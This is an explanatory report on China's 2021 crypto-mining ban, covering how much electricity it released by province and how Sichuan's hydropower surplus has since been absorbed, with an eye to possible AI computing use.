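# Power left behind by China's 2021 crypto-mining ban and its use for AI computing

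## Bitcoin mining in China and the 2021 ban

Bitcoin mining is the computing work that keeps the digital currency Bitcoin running and issues new coins. Until mid-2021, more of it took place in China than in any other country. Chinese authorities then shut the industry down within about half a year, first province by province and finally with a national notice. Miners shipped many of their machines abroad, but the dams, coal plants, substations and sheds remained. Training large AI models also takes a lot of electricity, which raises the question of whether the power the miners gave up now runs AI computing in China, or could do so without outsiders knowing.

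People who talk about the power the miners left behind may mean released power, stranded power or former mining sites. Released power is electricity that miners stopped using after the ban, regardless of who used it afterwards or whether a plant still generated it. Stranded power is electricity that a plant could generate but cannot sell, for lack of transmission lines or local buyers. A former mining site is the building, substation and grid connection that remain. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, if an aluminum smelter took over a dam's entire output the week after the miners left, none of the released power is stranded, but the shed beside the dam may still be empty.

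### What a mining machine does

Bitcoin has no central bank. Computers around the world keep copies of a shared ledger of payments. Roughly every ten minutes, one miner wins the right to add the next batch of payments, called a block, and collects newly issued coins. To compete, a mining machine guesses a number, combines it with the proposed block's data, and runs both through a fixed formula that produces a random-looking number. If the result falls below a set target, the miner wins. If not, the machine tries another number. Nobody has found a shortcut, so miners can win more often only by guessing faster. Hashrate is the number of guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second, and the whole Bitcoin network ran at about 150 EH/s in early June 2021, according to The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021).

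About every two weeks, the Bitcoin software adjusts the target to the current hashrate so that blocks keep arriving at the same pace. In 2021 the world's miners therefore shared about 900 new coins a day, however many machines they ran. A miner who adds machines gets a larger share of the coins, leaving less for the others, and increases the network's electricity use. The chips in these machines can only compute Bitcoin's formula. They cannot train AI models, so any AI use of a former mining site requires new hardware.

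Electricity made up more than 80% of bitcoin miners' cash operating expenses in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, at a median price of $45 per megawatt-hour. Most firms in the survey were American, but Chinese miners also depended on cheap electricity. In Sixth Tone's *As China Pursues a Green Future, Bitcoin Miners Feel the Squeeze*, Liu Fei, the head of Bixin Mining, one of China's largest mining companies, compared miners to nomads looking for water and grass.

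A bitcoin mine needs very little data capacity. Most miners join a mining pool, a service that combines the work of many miners. The pool sends each machine a short description of the block to work on, and the machine guesses on its own, reporting back only when it has a result good enough to prove that it is working. The pool can also see roughly where the machines connect from. D-Central's *What You Need to Know About ASIC Miner and Network Bandwidth* puts the traffic at 10 to 50 megabytes a day per machine, and the company's *Addressing Network Bandwidth and Load Issues in Mining Operations* gives about 15,000 machines as the limit for a 100-megabit line. D-Central sells mining equipment and these are rules of thumb, but they are consistent, since a 100-megabit line split 15,000 ways leaves each machine about 70 megabytes a day. At three kilowatts a machine, that line would serve a mine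 drawing 45 megawatts.

A training cluster is a large group of AI accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks) networked tightly enough to train one model together. Unlike mining machines, which work independently of one another, the accelerators have to exchange intermediate results throughout the training run.

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, equal to a million watts. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is an amount of energy, equal to one megawatt drawn for a thousand hours. Chinese officials usually count in kilowatt-hours, a billion of which make 1,000 GWh, or one terawatt-hour (TWh). The difference between rate and amount matters for hydropower because its output varies with the seasons. One terawatt-hour spread evenly over a year would run a 114 MW load continuously. If it arrives only in the six wettest months, it would run a 228 MW load for those months and nothing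 for the rest of the year.

### Dams in the wet season, coal in the dry

Xinjiang, in the far northwest, had 35.8% of the world's hashrate in April 2020, and Inner Mongolia, in the north, had 8.1%, according to Cambridge figures in Caixin's *Bitcoin Mining’s Days Are Numbered in One China Province* (2021). Both get most of their electricity from coal. Sichuan, in the southwest, had another 10%, according to Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021), and neighboring Yunnan had about 5%, according to Barrett's *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining* (2021). These two rely largely on hydropower. Together, the four regions made up about nine-tenths of China's 65.1% share of the world's hashrate.

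This changed between spring and late summer. Sichuan's rivers swell with the summer rains, and four-fifths of the province's hydropower is run-of-the-river, meaning that the dams have no reservoirs to store water for later. For some months the dams could generate more power than local customers would buy or transmission lines could carry to other provinces. Operators then curtailed output, deliberately generating less than the water allowed. Sixth Tone put Sichuan's curtailment in 2020 at over 20 billion kilowatt-hours (20 TWh), equal to 5.7% of production. Bitcoin miners were nearly ideal customers for these dams because they could truck their machines to a remote valley, run them with only a low-bandwidth internet connection, and move them out again in autumn.

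Sichuan runs short of electricity in the dry months, when it generates up to about a quarter of its power from fossil fuels and buys more from other provinces. Miners went north during those months, to where coal plants ran at a steady output all year. Inner Mongolia also had cold, dry air, which suits mining machines, and until February 2021 it charged heavy industrial companies less per unit of electricity the more they used.

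Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracked this migration through the records of four mining pools. During the 2020 wet season, Sichuan's share of Chinese hashrate rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6% (Rauchs, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, 2021). The pools covered only about 37% of the world network, so the exact percentages may be some way off. Hashrate also measures guesses rather than electricity, and older machines use more electricity per guess. The movement itself is hard to doubt. If no machines had left Xinjiang or shut down there, China's total hashrate would have had to grow almost sixfold in a few months to lower the region's share that much, and it did not.

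Many bitcoin miners in Yunnan and Sichuan avoided the public grid and its fees by taking power through lines run directly from small hydropower stations. The Block's *Here's what Yunnan is actually doing with bitcoin mining* describes this as a fairly common practice in a legal grey area. Grid companies had helped to cause it. In November 2017, a county branch of State Grid, the main state utility, ordered grid-connected hydropower stations in its part of Sichuan to stop producing bitcoin. Yicai Global's *Power company in Sichuan orders grid-connected hydropower stations to stop bitcoin production* reports that miners said they would move to Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia or dams with no grid connection. A former mining site in Yunnan or Sichuan may therefore have no power supply except a private line from one small dam.

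### Mines under the name of data centers

Poorer regions wanted investment, and mining looked like high technology. Local governments let mines register as data centers and gave them discounts on electricity and land. In July 2019 Sichuan decided to set up demonstration zones for energy-intensive industries that would use surplus summer hydropower, and from 2020 it had a three-year policy of supporting "blockchain" firms with that surplus.

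Caixin's *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) describes one of the mines that grew up under this regime, in Heishui county, about 300 kilometers from the provincial capital. Its owner had negotiated a deal with a state-owned hydropower plant. At its peak, the mine had 80,000 machines, 2,000 giant fans and 80 staff. The owner had more than ten mines in Sichuan, which people in the industry thought used an eighth of the province's Bitcoin-mining electricity. He was a regular guest at government meetings, where officials recognized him as a model energy consumer who had helped lift local people out of poverty.

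Sichuan ordered 26 mines to shut in June 2021. According to Feng and Borak, in *Bitcoin dreams dry up in China*, nine of them had earlier won official praise as model enterprises for using surplus power, and most of the 26 had "technology" or "big data" in their company names. Such names in Chinese company records and local announcements from those years are therefore weak evidence of what a business did. A "big data center" beside a Sichuan dam in 2019 may never have held an ordinary server, and a firm's use of such a name today does not show that it moved from mining into AI.

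### How the ban unfolded

Before 2021 the central government had restricted the use of Bitcoin as money but mostly left mining alone. In 2013 it barred financial institutions from handling the currency, and in 2017 it closed domestic trading platforms. In April 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, proposed adding mining to a list of industries to eliminate, but left it out of the final version.

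Inner Mongolia acted first, after Beijing reprimanded it for missing its energy targets. Its planners published a draft ban in late February 2021, and on March 9 three regional agencies ruled out new cryptocurrency mines and gave existing ones until April to close, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia to shut down cryptocurrency mining projects in April* (2021). In April, a fatal coal mine accident in Xinjiang led to safety checks that interrupted the power supply of Bitcoin mines there, and hashrate fell by up to 30%. Worry about illicit coal digging to power Bitcoin mines helped set off the national crackdown, according to Bloomberg's *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021).

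On May 21, the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee, under Vice-Premier Liu He, called on officials to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin". The official account, gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), includes the phrase in a list of financial risks, sets no deadline and does not mention electricity. South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies* noted that this was the first time China's cabinet had targeted mining. The provinces carried out the crackdown, and Inner Mongolia, which had already set up a platform for the public to report miners, proposed heavy penalties within days, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021).

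On June 9 the planning office of Changji prefecture in Xinjiang told officials in the Zhundong industrial park to shut down all mining by 2 p.m. that day. Zhundong covers 15,500 square kilometers, has its own coal-fired power plants, and housed some of the largest mines in the country. The order did not apply to the rest of Xinjiang. At about the same time, Qinghai, a western province with only about 0.26% of world hashrate, ordered all mining to stop. It also barred data centers, industrial parks and power stations from giving miners land or power, according to Deng in *China’s bitcoin crackdown*.

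Yunnan's part in the ban is often overstated. Barrett explained that the Yunnan Energy Bureau had ordered only a clean-up of mines that bought power directly from stations and bypassed the grid. Violators had until the end of June. Several outlets reported on the weekend of June 12 that the province had banned mining, but withdrew the story after deciding that the notice they had relied on was fake. By the end of September the province had told 246 small and midsize hydropower stations to stop supplying miners, according to Forkast's *China’s Yunnan province eradicates illegal power supply for Bitcoin mining*.

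Miners had hoped that Sichuan would spare them. Just after the Zhundong order, the pool BTC.top was still concentrating its Chinese machines there for the high-water season, its representative told Forkast in *Hashrate drops as Chinese crypto mining ban extended to more provinces*. On June 18 the province's planning and energy agencies ordered State Grid's Sichuan branch to cut off 26 companies by Sunday, June 20. They also told every electricity supplier to check its customers, disconnect any miner at once and report by June 25, according to Ye and Feng in *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies*. The 26 were the projects that officials had already inspected, so the number doesn't cover all of Sichuan's mines. The Heishui mine shut down at 9 p.m. on June 19. By June 21 the world's hashrate was 48% below its May peak.

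Carbon cannot have been the main reason for closing mines that ran on hydropower. Some Bitcoin enthusiasts concluded that the campaign was purely political. Barrett (2021), in *China is rationing hydropower*, offers a more practical explanation: drought had cut the dams' output while demand for their power was rising, and miners had the lowest priority because they created few jobs. The two explanations are compatible, since the shortage gave provinces a reason to use the permission they had from the May 21 statement. But if Barrett is right, the surplus that had drawn miners to the southwest was already shrinking when they left.

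The national rules followed on September 24, when the NDRC and ten other agencies issued a notice often cited as Circular 1283. (The central bank published a separate notice against trading in virtual currencies the same day.) The eleven agencies prohibited new mining projects and told provinces to phase out existing ones. They also made the ban a criterion in judging how well local governments save energy, as Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported. According to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021), power companies, particularly small hydropower firms, may not supply mines through the grid or a dedicated line, and nobody may mine under the name of a data center. For mines still winding down, the agencies added a surcharge of at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which Sichuan raised to 2 yuan, around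 three times the ordinary commercial price. The authorities enforce the notice by restricting power, credit and subsidies, and courts have since refused to uphold mining contracts, but the notice does not make mining itself a crime.

The agencies instructed officials to distinguish mining from blockchain, big data and cloud computing, industries that the state wanted to grow. The owner of a closed mine could therefore lawfully fill the building with ordinary servers, if a supplier would connect it and the owner could find customers. At least in some places, though, the owner would be watched more closely than before. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022) required every data center operator in the city to inspect its own halls and sign a pledge not to mine. The penalties were higher electricity prices and a mark on the operator's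 public credit record.

The ban is still in force. On February 6, 2026, the central bank and seven other departments renewed it in a broader notice on virtual currencies and said that existing mining projects will be terminated, according to Reed Smith's *China's new regulatory framework on RWA tokenisation*. So regulators still saw mines in China that needed closing more than four years after Circular 1283.

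## How much power the ban released

Nobody metered China's bitcoin mines as a group, so every figure for the power the ban released is an estimate. Calculations from hashrate give an average of about 5.3 gigawatts (GW), and calculations from provincial electricity statistics give about 6.4 GW. Official tallies of closed mines are much lower, but they leave out most of the country. A figure of 5 to 6 GW fits this evidence best, although the two main methods give very different provincial breakdowns.

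### From hashrate to gigawatts

In April 2021, the last full month before the national crackdown, China had 46% of the world's hashrate, according to Rauchs. Multiplying that share by the power draw of the whole Bitcoin network gives the power that miners in China used, if their machines were about as efficient as those elsewhere.

The network's power draw is itself the output of a model. Researchers at Cambridge assume that miners run only machines that earn more than their electricity costs, and derive a plausible mix of hardware from that. As the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains, they publish a floor, a ceiling and a best guess, because nobody can observe the true figure. The hardware mix has an average efficiency in joules per terahash (J/TH), meaning the energy that a trillion guesses take. The units work out neatly: a network running at 1 EH/s and 1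 J/TH draws 1 MW. For April 2021:

46% × 165 EH/s × 70 J/TH ≈ 5,300 MW, or 5.3 GW

The hashrate is the midpoint between the mid-May peak of 180 EH/s and the early June level of about 150 EH/s, a rough stand-in for April. The efficiency figures come from *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023), which describes the first major revision of the Cambridge model. Average energy use rose from about 50 J/TH in October 2020 to nearly 70 J/TH in February 2021, because a high Bitcoin price made old, inefficient machines profitable again. The Chinese load comes to 4.4 GW at the 2021 average of 63.6 J/TH and a hashrate of 150 EH/s, and to 5.8 GW at 70 J/TH and 180 EH/s. These figures cover only the machines, and fans and transformer losses might add a tenth.

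Many older figures are higher, partly because the original Cambridge model gave too much weight to old machines. It assumed that every profitable type of machine less than five years old contributed equally to the hashrate. Neumueller compared this assumption with one manufacturer's sales records, found that newer machines contributed more, and cut the estimate for the whole network in 2021 from 104.0 to 89.0 TWh. Dialogue Earth's *‘Great mining migration’*, written before the revision, cites about 120 TWh a year, or 13.7 GW, which would put China's 46% share at 6.3 GW. Mellor (2021), in *Is China’s Bitcoin crackdown cutting mining’s emissions—or shifting them somewhere else?*, gives 86 TWh for China alone in 2020, about two-thirds of the world total. That implies the whole network used 129 TWh in 2020, more than even the old model's estimate for 2021, so the 86 TWh figure is almost certainly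 too high.

The 46% share is less certain than the efficiency figure. It rests on the four pools' 37% sample of the network, and Cambridge warned of an earlier version that the sample "may not be fully representative", as Asia Times reported. Until early 2021 all the participating pools were Chinese. The researchers then added Foundry USA, whose customers are mostly American, for February to April 2021, which may have lowered China's share. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) provides a check that doesn't depend on the pools' customer lists. World hashrate fell from 180 EH/s in mid-May to just under 90 EH/s at the end of June, which suggests that China had 50% to 60% of it. Using 55% instead of 46% in the power calculation gives 6.4 GW.

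April was also unusual because of Inner Mongolia's deadline for closing crypto mines and the power cuts in Xinjiang. Tully (2021) reported in *How much Bitcoin comes from dirty coal?* that the power cuts stopped at least a third of all Bitcoin mining. If China had only 46% of the world's hashrate, Xinjiang must have had more than 70% of China's, compared with 55% a year earlier. That share is possible in the dry season, but the 46% figure could also be too low.

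The ban caused only part of the drop in May and June. Hashrate had already fallen by nearly 20% in the week before May 20, partly because Sichuan was short of power and capped supply to heavy users, according to The Block's *Bitcoin hash rate drops as Sichuan miners face short-term power cap* (2021). The 180 EH/s peak is also a noisy estimate, because analysts infer hashrate from how fast miners find blocks, which depends partly on luck. UNIKO's Hardware (2021) cites a peak of almost 198 EH/s from a different data service.

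Miners can also hide their location from a pool by routing traffic through a server elsewhere. Most had little reason to do so before the ban but a strong one afterward. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* puts China's share at zero in July and August 2021 and at 21.11% in January 2022, so some of the released power either returned to mining within months or never left it. The estimate also leaves out every coin except Bitcoin, and including the others would raise the total by an unknown amount. Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, ran on graphics processors that people could keep almost anywhere, and no comparable map of its miners exists.

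Splitting the 5.3 GW by province requires older data, and the result depends on the season. In April 2020, Xinjiang had 55% of Chinese hashrate, Sichuan 15%, Inner Mongolia 12% and Yunnan 8%. Applied to 5.3 GW, these shares give 2.9 GW in Xinjiang, 0.8 GW in Sichuan, 0.7 GW in Inner Mongolia and 0.4 GW in Yunnan, with about 0.5 GW elsewhere. The same calculation using shares from the height of the 2020 wet season gives 3.2 GW in Sichuan and 0.5 GW in Xinjiang.

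### What provincial electricity statistics show

George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, estimated the effect without any assumptions about mining machines. The three economists, based in Singapore, compared electricity use in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan with use in China's other 27 provinces. Looking only at the mining provinces before and after the ban would be misleading, because the pandemic, the weather and economic growth were all changing demand at the same time. They therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other provinces from the change in the mining provinces:

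effect = (mining provinces after − before) − (other provinces after − before)

As a hypothetical example, if use fell by 2% in the mining provinces and rose by 3% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a fall of 5 percentage points. The method works only if use would have changed at the same rate in both groups without the ban. George and colleagues found no sign that the two groups were already diverging in the months before it.

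The study uses monthly data from January 2018 to July 2023 and treats May 2021 as the first month of the ban. It adjusts for the weather, for each province's usual seasonal pattern and long-run trend, and for anything that affected all provinces equally in a given month. It uses the pool data only to identify the four mining provinces, so errors in the exact shares have little effect on the results.

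After the ban, electricity use in the average mining province fell by 1,170 GWh a month, or about 5%. Across all four provinces, it fell by 4,679 GWh a month, equal to 0.59% of China's consumption. An average month has 730 hours, so this equals a constant load of 6.4 GW.

The uncertainty is large, with a standard error of 669 GWh per province and a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 2,480 GWh to a rise of about 140 GWh. For the four provinces together, that is a range from a fall of 13.6 GW to a rise of 0.8 GW. The result is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. A variant that weights the comparison provinces to resemble the mining provinces before the ban gives a fall of 1,039 GWh per province, or 5.7 GW in total, and its confidence interval just excludes zero.

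George and colleagues' estimate stays between 1,127 and 1,247 GWh when they adjust for COVID-19 restrictions, the brightness of lights at night (a proxy for economic activity) and official warnings to provinces that had missed energy targets. When they use each province's own ban date, it is 1,245 GWh, but with a standard error of 824 GWh.

A separate model, which combines Chinese provinces with American states, gives a coefficient of −1,692 GWh. This is the ban's effect on electricity use in Chinese mining provinces relative to American mining states, where use rose by 419 GWh. Subtracting that rise leaves a fall of 1,273 GWh compared with other Chinese provinces, close to the main result. George and colleagues treat 1,692 GWh as the whole Chinese effect, so they calculate that mining's move to the United States offset 31% of the fall in China. With 1,273 GWh, the offset is about 41%.

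The provincial results are harder to believe than the average. Electricity use fell by 2,867 GWh a month (3.9 GW) in Inner Mongolia and by 1,738 GWh (2.4 GW) in Yunnan. In Xinjiang, the largest mining region for most of the year, it fell by only 444 GWh (0.6 GW). In Sichuan, it rose by 354 GWh, which is not distinguishable from zero. The reported margins of error for single provinces are narrow, but the standard formula tends to understate uncertainty when only one province in the comparison is affected.

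George and colleagues suggest that miners in Sichuan kept operating secretly beside small dams, and that the province enforced the ban leniently at first. New customers may instead have taken up the power. The study measures only the change in a province's total consumption, so if a new factory in Sichuan drew as much power as the miners had, the estimate would be zero even though the miners had freed all of that power. The data run for more than two years after the ban, long enough for new industry to arrive.

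### Generation and exports

Fossil generation, mostly from coal, fell by 953 GWh a month in the average mining province, or 5.5%. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 177 GWh to one of 1,729, so this result is firmer than the one for consumption. Weighting the comparison provinces gives a similar figure, but with an interval that includes zero. Generation fell by 1,796 GWh in Inner Mongolia, 1,014 in Xinjiang and 903 in Yunnan, while the change in Sichuan was too small to distinguish from zero. George and colleagues infer that coal plants adjusted their output to the miners' demand even in provinces with a lot of hydropower, because miners who bought hydropower left less of it for other customers, who then had to use coal. They estimate that China's carbon emissions fell by about 0.35% as a result of the ban.

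Hydropower generation rose by 1,131 GWh a month per province (interval about 130 to 2,130). The ban can't explain this increase, which George and colleagues attribute to two giant dams that were starting up on the upper Yangtze, Baihetan (16 GW) and Wudongde (10 GW). They found no clear change in wind or solar generation. When they adjusted for each province's hydropower capacity, the fall in fossil generation grew to 1,125 GWh, so the dams did not cause that fall.

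After the ban, each of the four mining provinces exported an average of 1,679 GWh more electricity a month to other provinces (95% interval roughly 400 to 2,950 GWh). This was a 14% rise from the pre-ban average of 11,705 GWh a month per province. The study's introduction reads as if 1,679 GWh were the total increase for all four provinces. The total was about 6,700 GWh a month, equal to a constant 9.2 GW.

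Exports rose by more than the miners gave up, so the increase cannot consist only of released power. Sichuan and Yunnan, the two provinces with the new dams, accounted for nearly four-fifths of the rise. Sichuan's exports rose by 3,370 GWh, while its local consumption did not fall. Inner Mongolia is the clearest case of power moving from local use to export. Its exports rose by 1,358 GWh while its consumption and fossil generation fell, and it gained no comparable generating capacity.

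The results for Sichuan are inconsistent. A province's extra exports should equal its extra generation minus its extra consumption. For Sichuan, that is about 1,190 GWh a month, far below the 3,370 GWh in the export data. One possible reason is that the big dams stand on the border between Sichuan and Yunnan, so different statistics may assign their output to different provinces. For Inner Mongolia, the same calculation gives 1,454 GWh, reasonably close to the reported figure.

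### What else could have moved the numbers

Inner Mongolia accounts for more than half of the estimated fall in consumption, and it was restricting other industries at the same time. Its February 2021 plan would have ended reviews of new energy-intensive projects and cut energy use per unit of economic output by 3%, according to CGTN's *China's Inner Mongolia to end all cryptocurrency mining projects* (2021). The draft measures also required unauthorized operating plants to stop production until they met new conditions, and limited growth in the region's total energy use to about 1.9%. George and colleagues tried to account for such policies using the national list of nine provinces that received warnings in June 2021. Inner Mongolia was not on that list, so the adjustment does not remove the effect of the region's own restrictions.

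Power shortages in the second half of 2021 pose a similar problem. If rationing had reduced demand equally everywhere, comparing provinces would cancel out its effect. If rationing hit Yunnan's factories harder than those on the coast, it would account for some of Yunnan's apparent fall, and if it hit the coast harder, the study would understate the effect of the ban. None of the published checks measures rationing directly.

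Some provinces in the comparison group had miners too. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) describes searches for miners in Zhejiang and Jiangsu, which both count as non-mining provinces in the study. Closing those mines would have lowered consumption in the comparison group and made the estimated effect slightly too small.

The study's US results support the view that Chinese mining stopped and moved. After the ban, Chinese exports of mining equipment to the main mining countries rose by 30% relative to similar products, with most of the increase going to the United States. Electricity use in Texas, Georgia, New York, Kentucky and California rose by a combined 2,078 GWh a month, or about 2.8 GW. Old coal plants in mining states ran 1.8 hours longer a day.

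Another estimate in the same study suggests that mining loads are hard to infer from grid data. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a design that does not need mining, and George and colleagues estimate that American electricity use immediately fell by 6.8 to 16.6 GW, depending on how many days they compared. But they also say that Ethereum mining had been using about as much energy as Paraguay or Ghana, which is on the order of 2 GW worldwide. Most of the American drop must have had another cause. They used a different method for Ethereum, but both estimates require detecting a modest mining load within much larger total demand.

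### Tallies of closed mines

Inner Mongolia published the most useful official count. By September 2021 it had closed 45 mining projects, which officials said would save 6.58 TWh a year (Cryptonewz, 2021). That is an average load of 0.75 GW, or about 17 MW per project. The 45th project, in a government-run technology park, had 10,100 machines, which would have drawn about 30 MW at three kilowatts each. BeInCrypto, citing Inner Mongolia Daily, reported that the total later reached 49.

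The official figure of 0.75 GW is close to the 0.7 GW from the hashrate method, but less than a fifth of the 3.9 GW that George and colleagues found. Officials working toward an energy target had no obvious reason to understate their savings, though their figure excludes any mines they did not find. The simplest explanation is that most of the fall in Inner Mongolia came from steel, chemicals and other heavy industry. Replacing the study's figure for the region with the official one would reduce its total for the four provinces from 6.4 GW to about 3.3 GW, so the close match between the two national totals is partly coincidence.

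Far fewer figures are available for other provinces. Sichuan gave no power figures for its 26 listed projects. Most were registered mines in the province's hydropower parks, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*, so the list leaves out the many mines on private lines. If the 26 projects had been as large on average as those in Inner Mongolia, they would have drawn only 0.4 GW in total. That is probably too low even for the listed sites, because some mines in Sichuan were far larger. The Heishui mine, with 80,000 machines, could have drawn up to 240 MW. UNIKO's Hardware gives Sichuan's mining load as "8 million" without a unit. If that means kilowatts, the load would be 8 GW, more than any sound estimate for the whole of China.

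The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* reports that Xinjiang miners with a combined 1.9 GW had shut down after the order of June 9. This industry figure is unofficial, but the fall in hashrate supports it. The network's hashrate fell from about 150 EH/s in early June to 127 EH/s just before Sichuan's order of June 18. At 70 J/TH, the lost 23 EH/s would have used 1.6 GW. By the end of June, after Sichuan had cut off its miners, the network had lost at least another 37 EH/s, or 2.6 GW at the same efficiency. Some of the machines behind this second drop were outside Sichuan, but it is a better guide to how much power the province released than its list of 26 companies.

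Estimates of the average load released in each province, in GW:

| Province | Hashrate method (spring shares) | George and colleagues | Reported closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 2.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 (industry figure) |
| Inner Mongolia | 0.7 | 3.9 | 0.75 (official) |
| Sichuan | 0.8 (3.2 at the wet-season peak) | rise of 0.5 | no total published |
| Yunnan | 0.4 | 2.4 | no total published |
| Elsewhere | 0.5 | not estimated | no total published |
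| China | 5.3 | 6.4 (four provinces) | incomplete |

The hashrate method is more reliable for the provincial split. It agrees with the official count in Inner Mongolia and fits what happened to the network when Xinjiang and Sichuan closed their mines. The electricity study is more useful as a check on the national total, because it shows a fall of about the right size without relying on Cambridge's assumptions about machines. The estimate for Yunnan is the least certain, since the two methods differ there by a factor of five and no official total shows which is right.

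### Why the sites could carry more than the miners used

All these figures are average loads. The former mining sites had a larger capacity, the most power their substations and lines could deliver at once, mainly because miners who moved with the seasons needed a power connection in each location.

The pool data allow a rough estimate of the difference. Xinjiang and Sichuan together had 70% of Chinese hashrate at the start of the 2020 wet season and 71% at its peak. On a national load of 5.3 GW, that is about 3.7 GW of machines in either period. But miners used 2.9 GW of site capacity in Xinjiang in spring and 3.2 GW in Sichuan in summer, so the two provinces must have had at least 6.1 GW. Adding 1.6 GW for the rest of the country gives nearly 8 GW, about one and a half times the average load. The true capacity was probably higher still, since few sites run full all the time and other provinces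 also had seasonal swings.

Counting empty substations would therefore overstate how much power miners released. It would also overstate how much power a new user could draw year-round, because Sichuan's surplus was seasonal.

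## Where the power went in the four provinces

Very little of the power that miners gave up in 2021 is still unsold. Aluminum smelters in Yunnan now use at least four times as much power as the mines there did. Sichuan got new transmission lines to the east coast, and then a drought in 2022 left it short of power in what are normally its wettest months. In Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, most of the miners' electricity came from coal, so their departure mainly saved coal, and power exports from both regions have grown since. China has a lot of stranded power in 2026, but most of it comes from wind and solar farms built after the ban.

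### Spilled water and unburned coal

Most small dams in the southwest, having no reservoir, divert part of a river into a pipe, which drops to a turbine further down the valley. The output depends on the flow and the height of the drop:

power (kW) ≈ 9.8 × flow (cubic meters per second) × drop (meters) × efficiency

Ten cubic meters of water a second falling 100 meters generates 8.8 MW at 90% efficiency, enough for about 2,900 mining machines. If the miners leave and nobody else wants the power, the operator closes the valve and lets the river run past, and the energy in that water is lost. Because the water is free, the operator would rather sell the power at almost any price than spill the water, which is how miners got cheap summer power. A dam with a large reservoir can save the water for winter, at least until the reservoir is full.

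A coal plant burns less coal when it loses a customer. Chinese plants need about 0.3 kilograms of standard coal per kilowatt-hour, so if Xinjiang's miners drew 2.9 GW all year, their departure cut coal use by about 7.6 million tonnes a year. The plants keep the spare capacity and could generate the same amount again in any month, day or night, which a small dam can't, but the buyer would have to pay enough to cover the coal.

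The coal saved by the ban soon went to other uses. By September 2021, coal was so scarce that many Chinese provinces rationed electricity. Nobody can say which part of a coal plant's spare capacity in 2026 once served miners, because one idle megawatt is much like another. For the coal regions, it is more useful to ask how much spare capacity exists and what a new user would pay for it.

### Sichuan

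The surplus that attracted miners to Sichuan was larger than their demand. The province's dams curtailed 20 TWh in 2020. Spread over five wet months, that would average about 5.5 GW, in addition to the roughly 3.2 GW that miners used at the summer peak. If nothing else had changed in 2021, closing the mines would have sent more water over the spillways.

In June 2021, the month in which Sichuan cut off its miners, State Grid opened an 8 GW line from the Yalong River area in the province's southwest to Jiangxi in eastern China. The first turbines at the Baihetan dam started the same month, and two more 8 GW lines opened in July and December 2022 to carry its power to Jiangsu and Zhejiang. Much of this capacity serves new dams, so not all of the 24 GW was available for the old surplus. An older line from the Xiangjiaba dam to Shanghai, which can meet 40% of the city's demand, also had spare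 capacity in 2021, according to Barrett. David Fishman, an energy consultant interviewed by Barrett, thought that Sichuan's oversupply might have turned into a shortage by then.

Events proved Fishman right in August 2022, when the rivers feeding Sichuan's dams carried about half their normal water during an extreme heat wave and drought. The province told factories in most of its cities to stop for about ten days so that homes would have enough power. Such a shortage can happen again in any hot, dry summer, because air conditioning pushes Sichuan's demand to its peak in July and August, when the dams are supposed to have power to spare.

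Sichuan's hydropower operators now treat summer water as scarce. In June 2026 the Dadu River flooded, and within weeks the weather turned hot and dry. Operators kept part of the floodwater by letting the Pubugou reservoir rise 3.6 meters above its usual flood-season limit, and generated an extra 0.4 TWh as a result, according to Economic Daily's *跳出“靠水吃水”转向主动控能* (2026). They would have had little reason to do this if Sichuan had surplus power all summer. Factories and other users in the province can now also cut 9 GW of demand on request.

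Three large reservoirs on the Yalong can store enough summer water to generate about 30 TWh, two-thirds of the total for Sichuan's large reservoirs. On August 1, 2026, the river's dams held 17.8 TWh, according to *雅砻江流域2300万千瓦投产装机全面投入电力保供* (卢, 2026), so they had room for about 12 TWh more. Transmission still limits individual dams. At Lianghekou, the furthest upstream of the three, generation in July was 60% higher than a year earlier and the 3 GW line out of the valley ran at full power. Solar farms on the plateau share that line, so on sunny days the dam can make room for them by holding back water that a dam with no reservoir would have to spill.

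Supply varies a lot even on the Yalong, which has big reservoirs. Low inflow cut the river's output by 20% in the first half of 2026, but from July daily inflow to its three main power stations was 23% to 48% higher than a year earlier, according to 中财网's *川投能源Q3来水修复 大渡河投产打开增长空间* (2026).

Sichuan has also extended its grid further into the mountains. For the summer of 2025, it finished 13 projects with 704 kilometers of new lines, which raised the grid's supply capacity by 6.55 GW (卢, 2025, *四川电网13项迎峰度夏重点工程全部建成投运*). One of them connected the Bala dam and nearby solar farms, 746 MW in all, four months ahead of schedule. Bala is in Ngawa, the same prefecture as the Heishui mine. Miners had gone to valleys like these because weak transmission lines left surplus power there, and each new line reduces that surplus.

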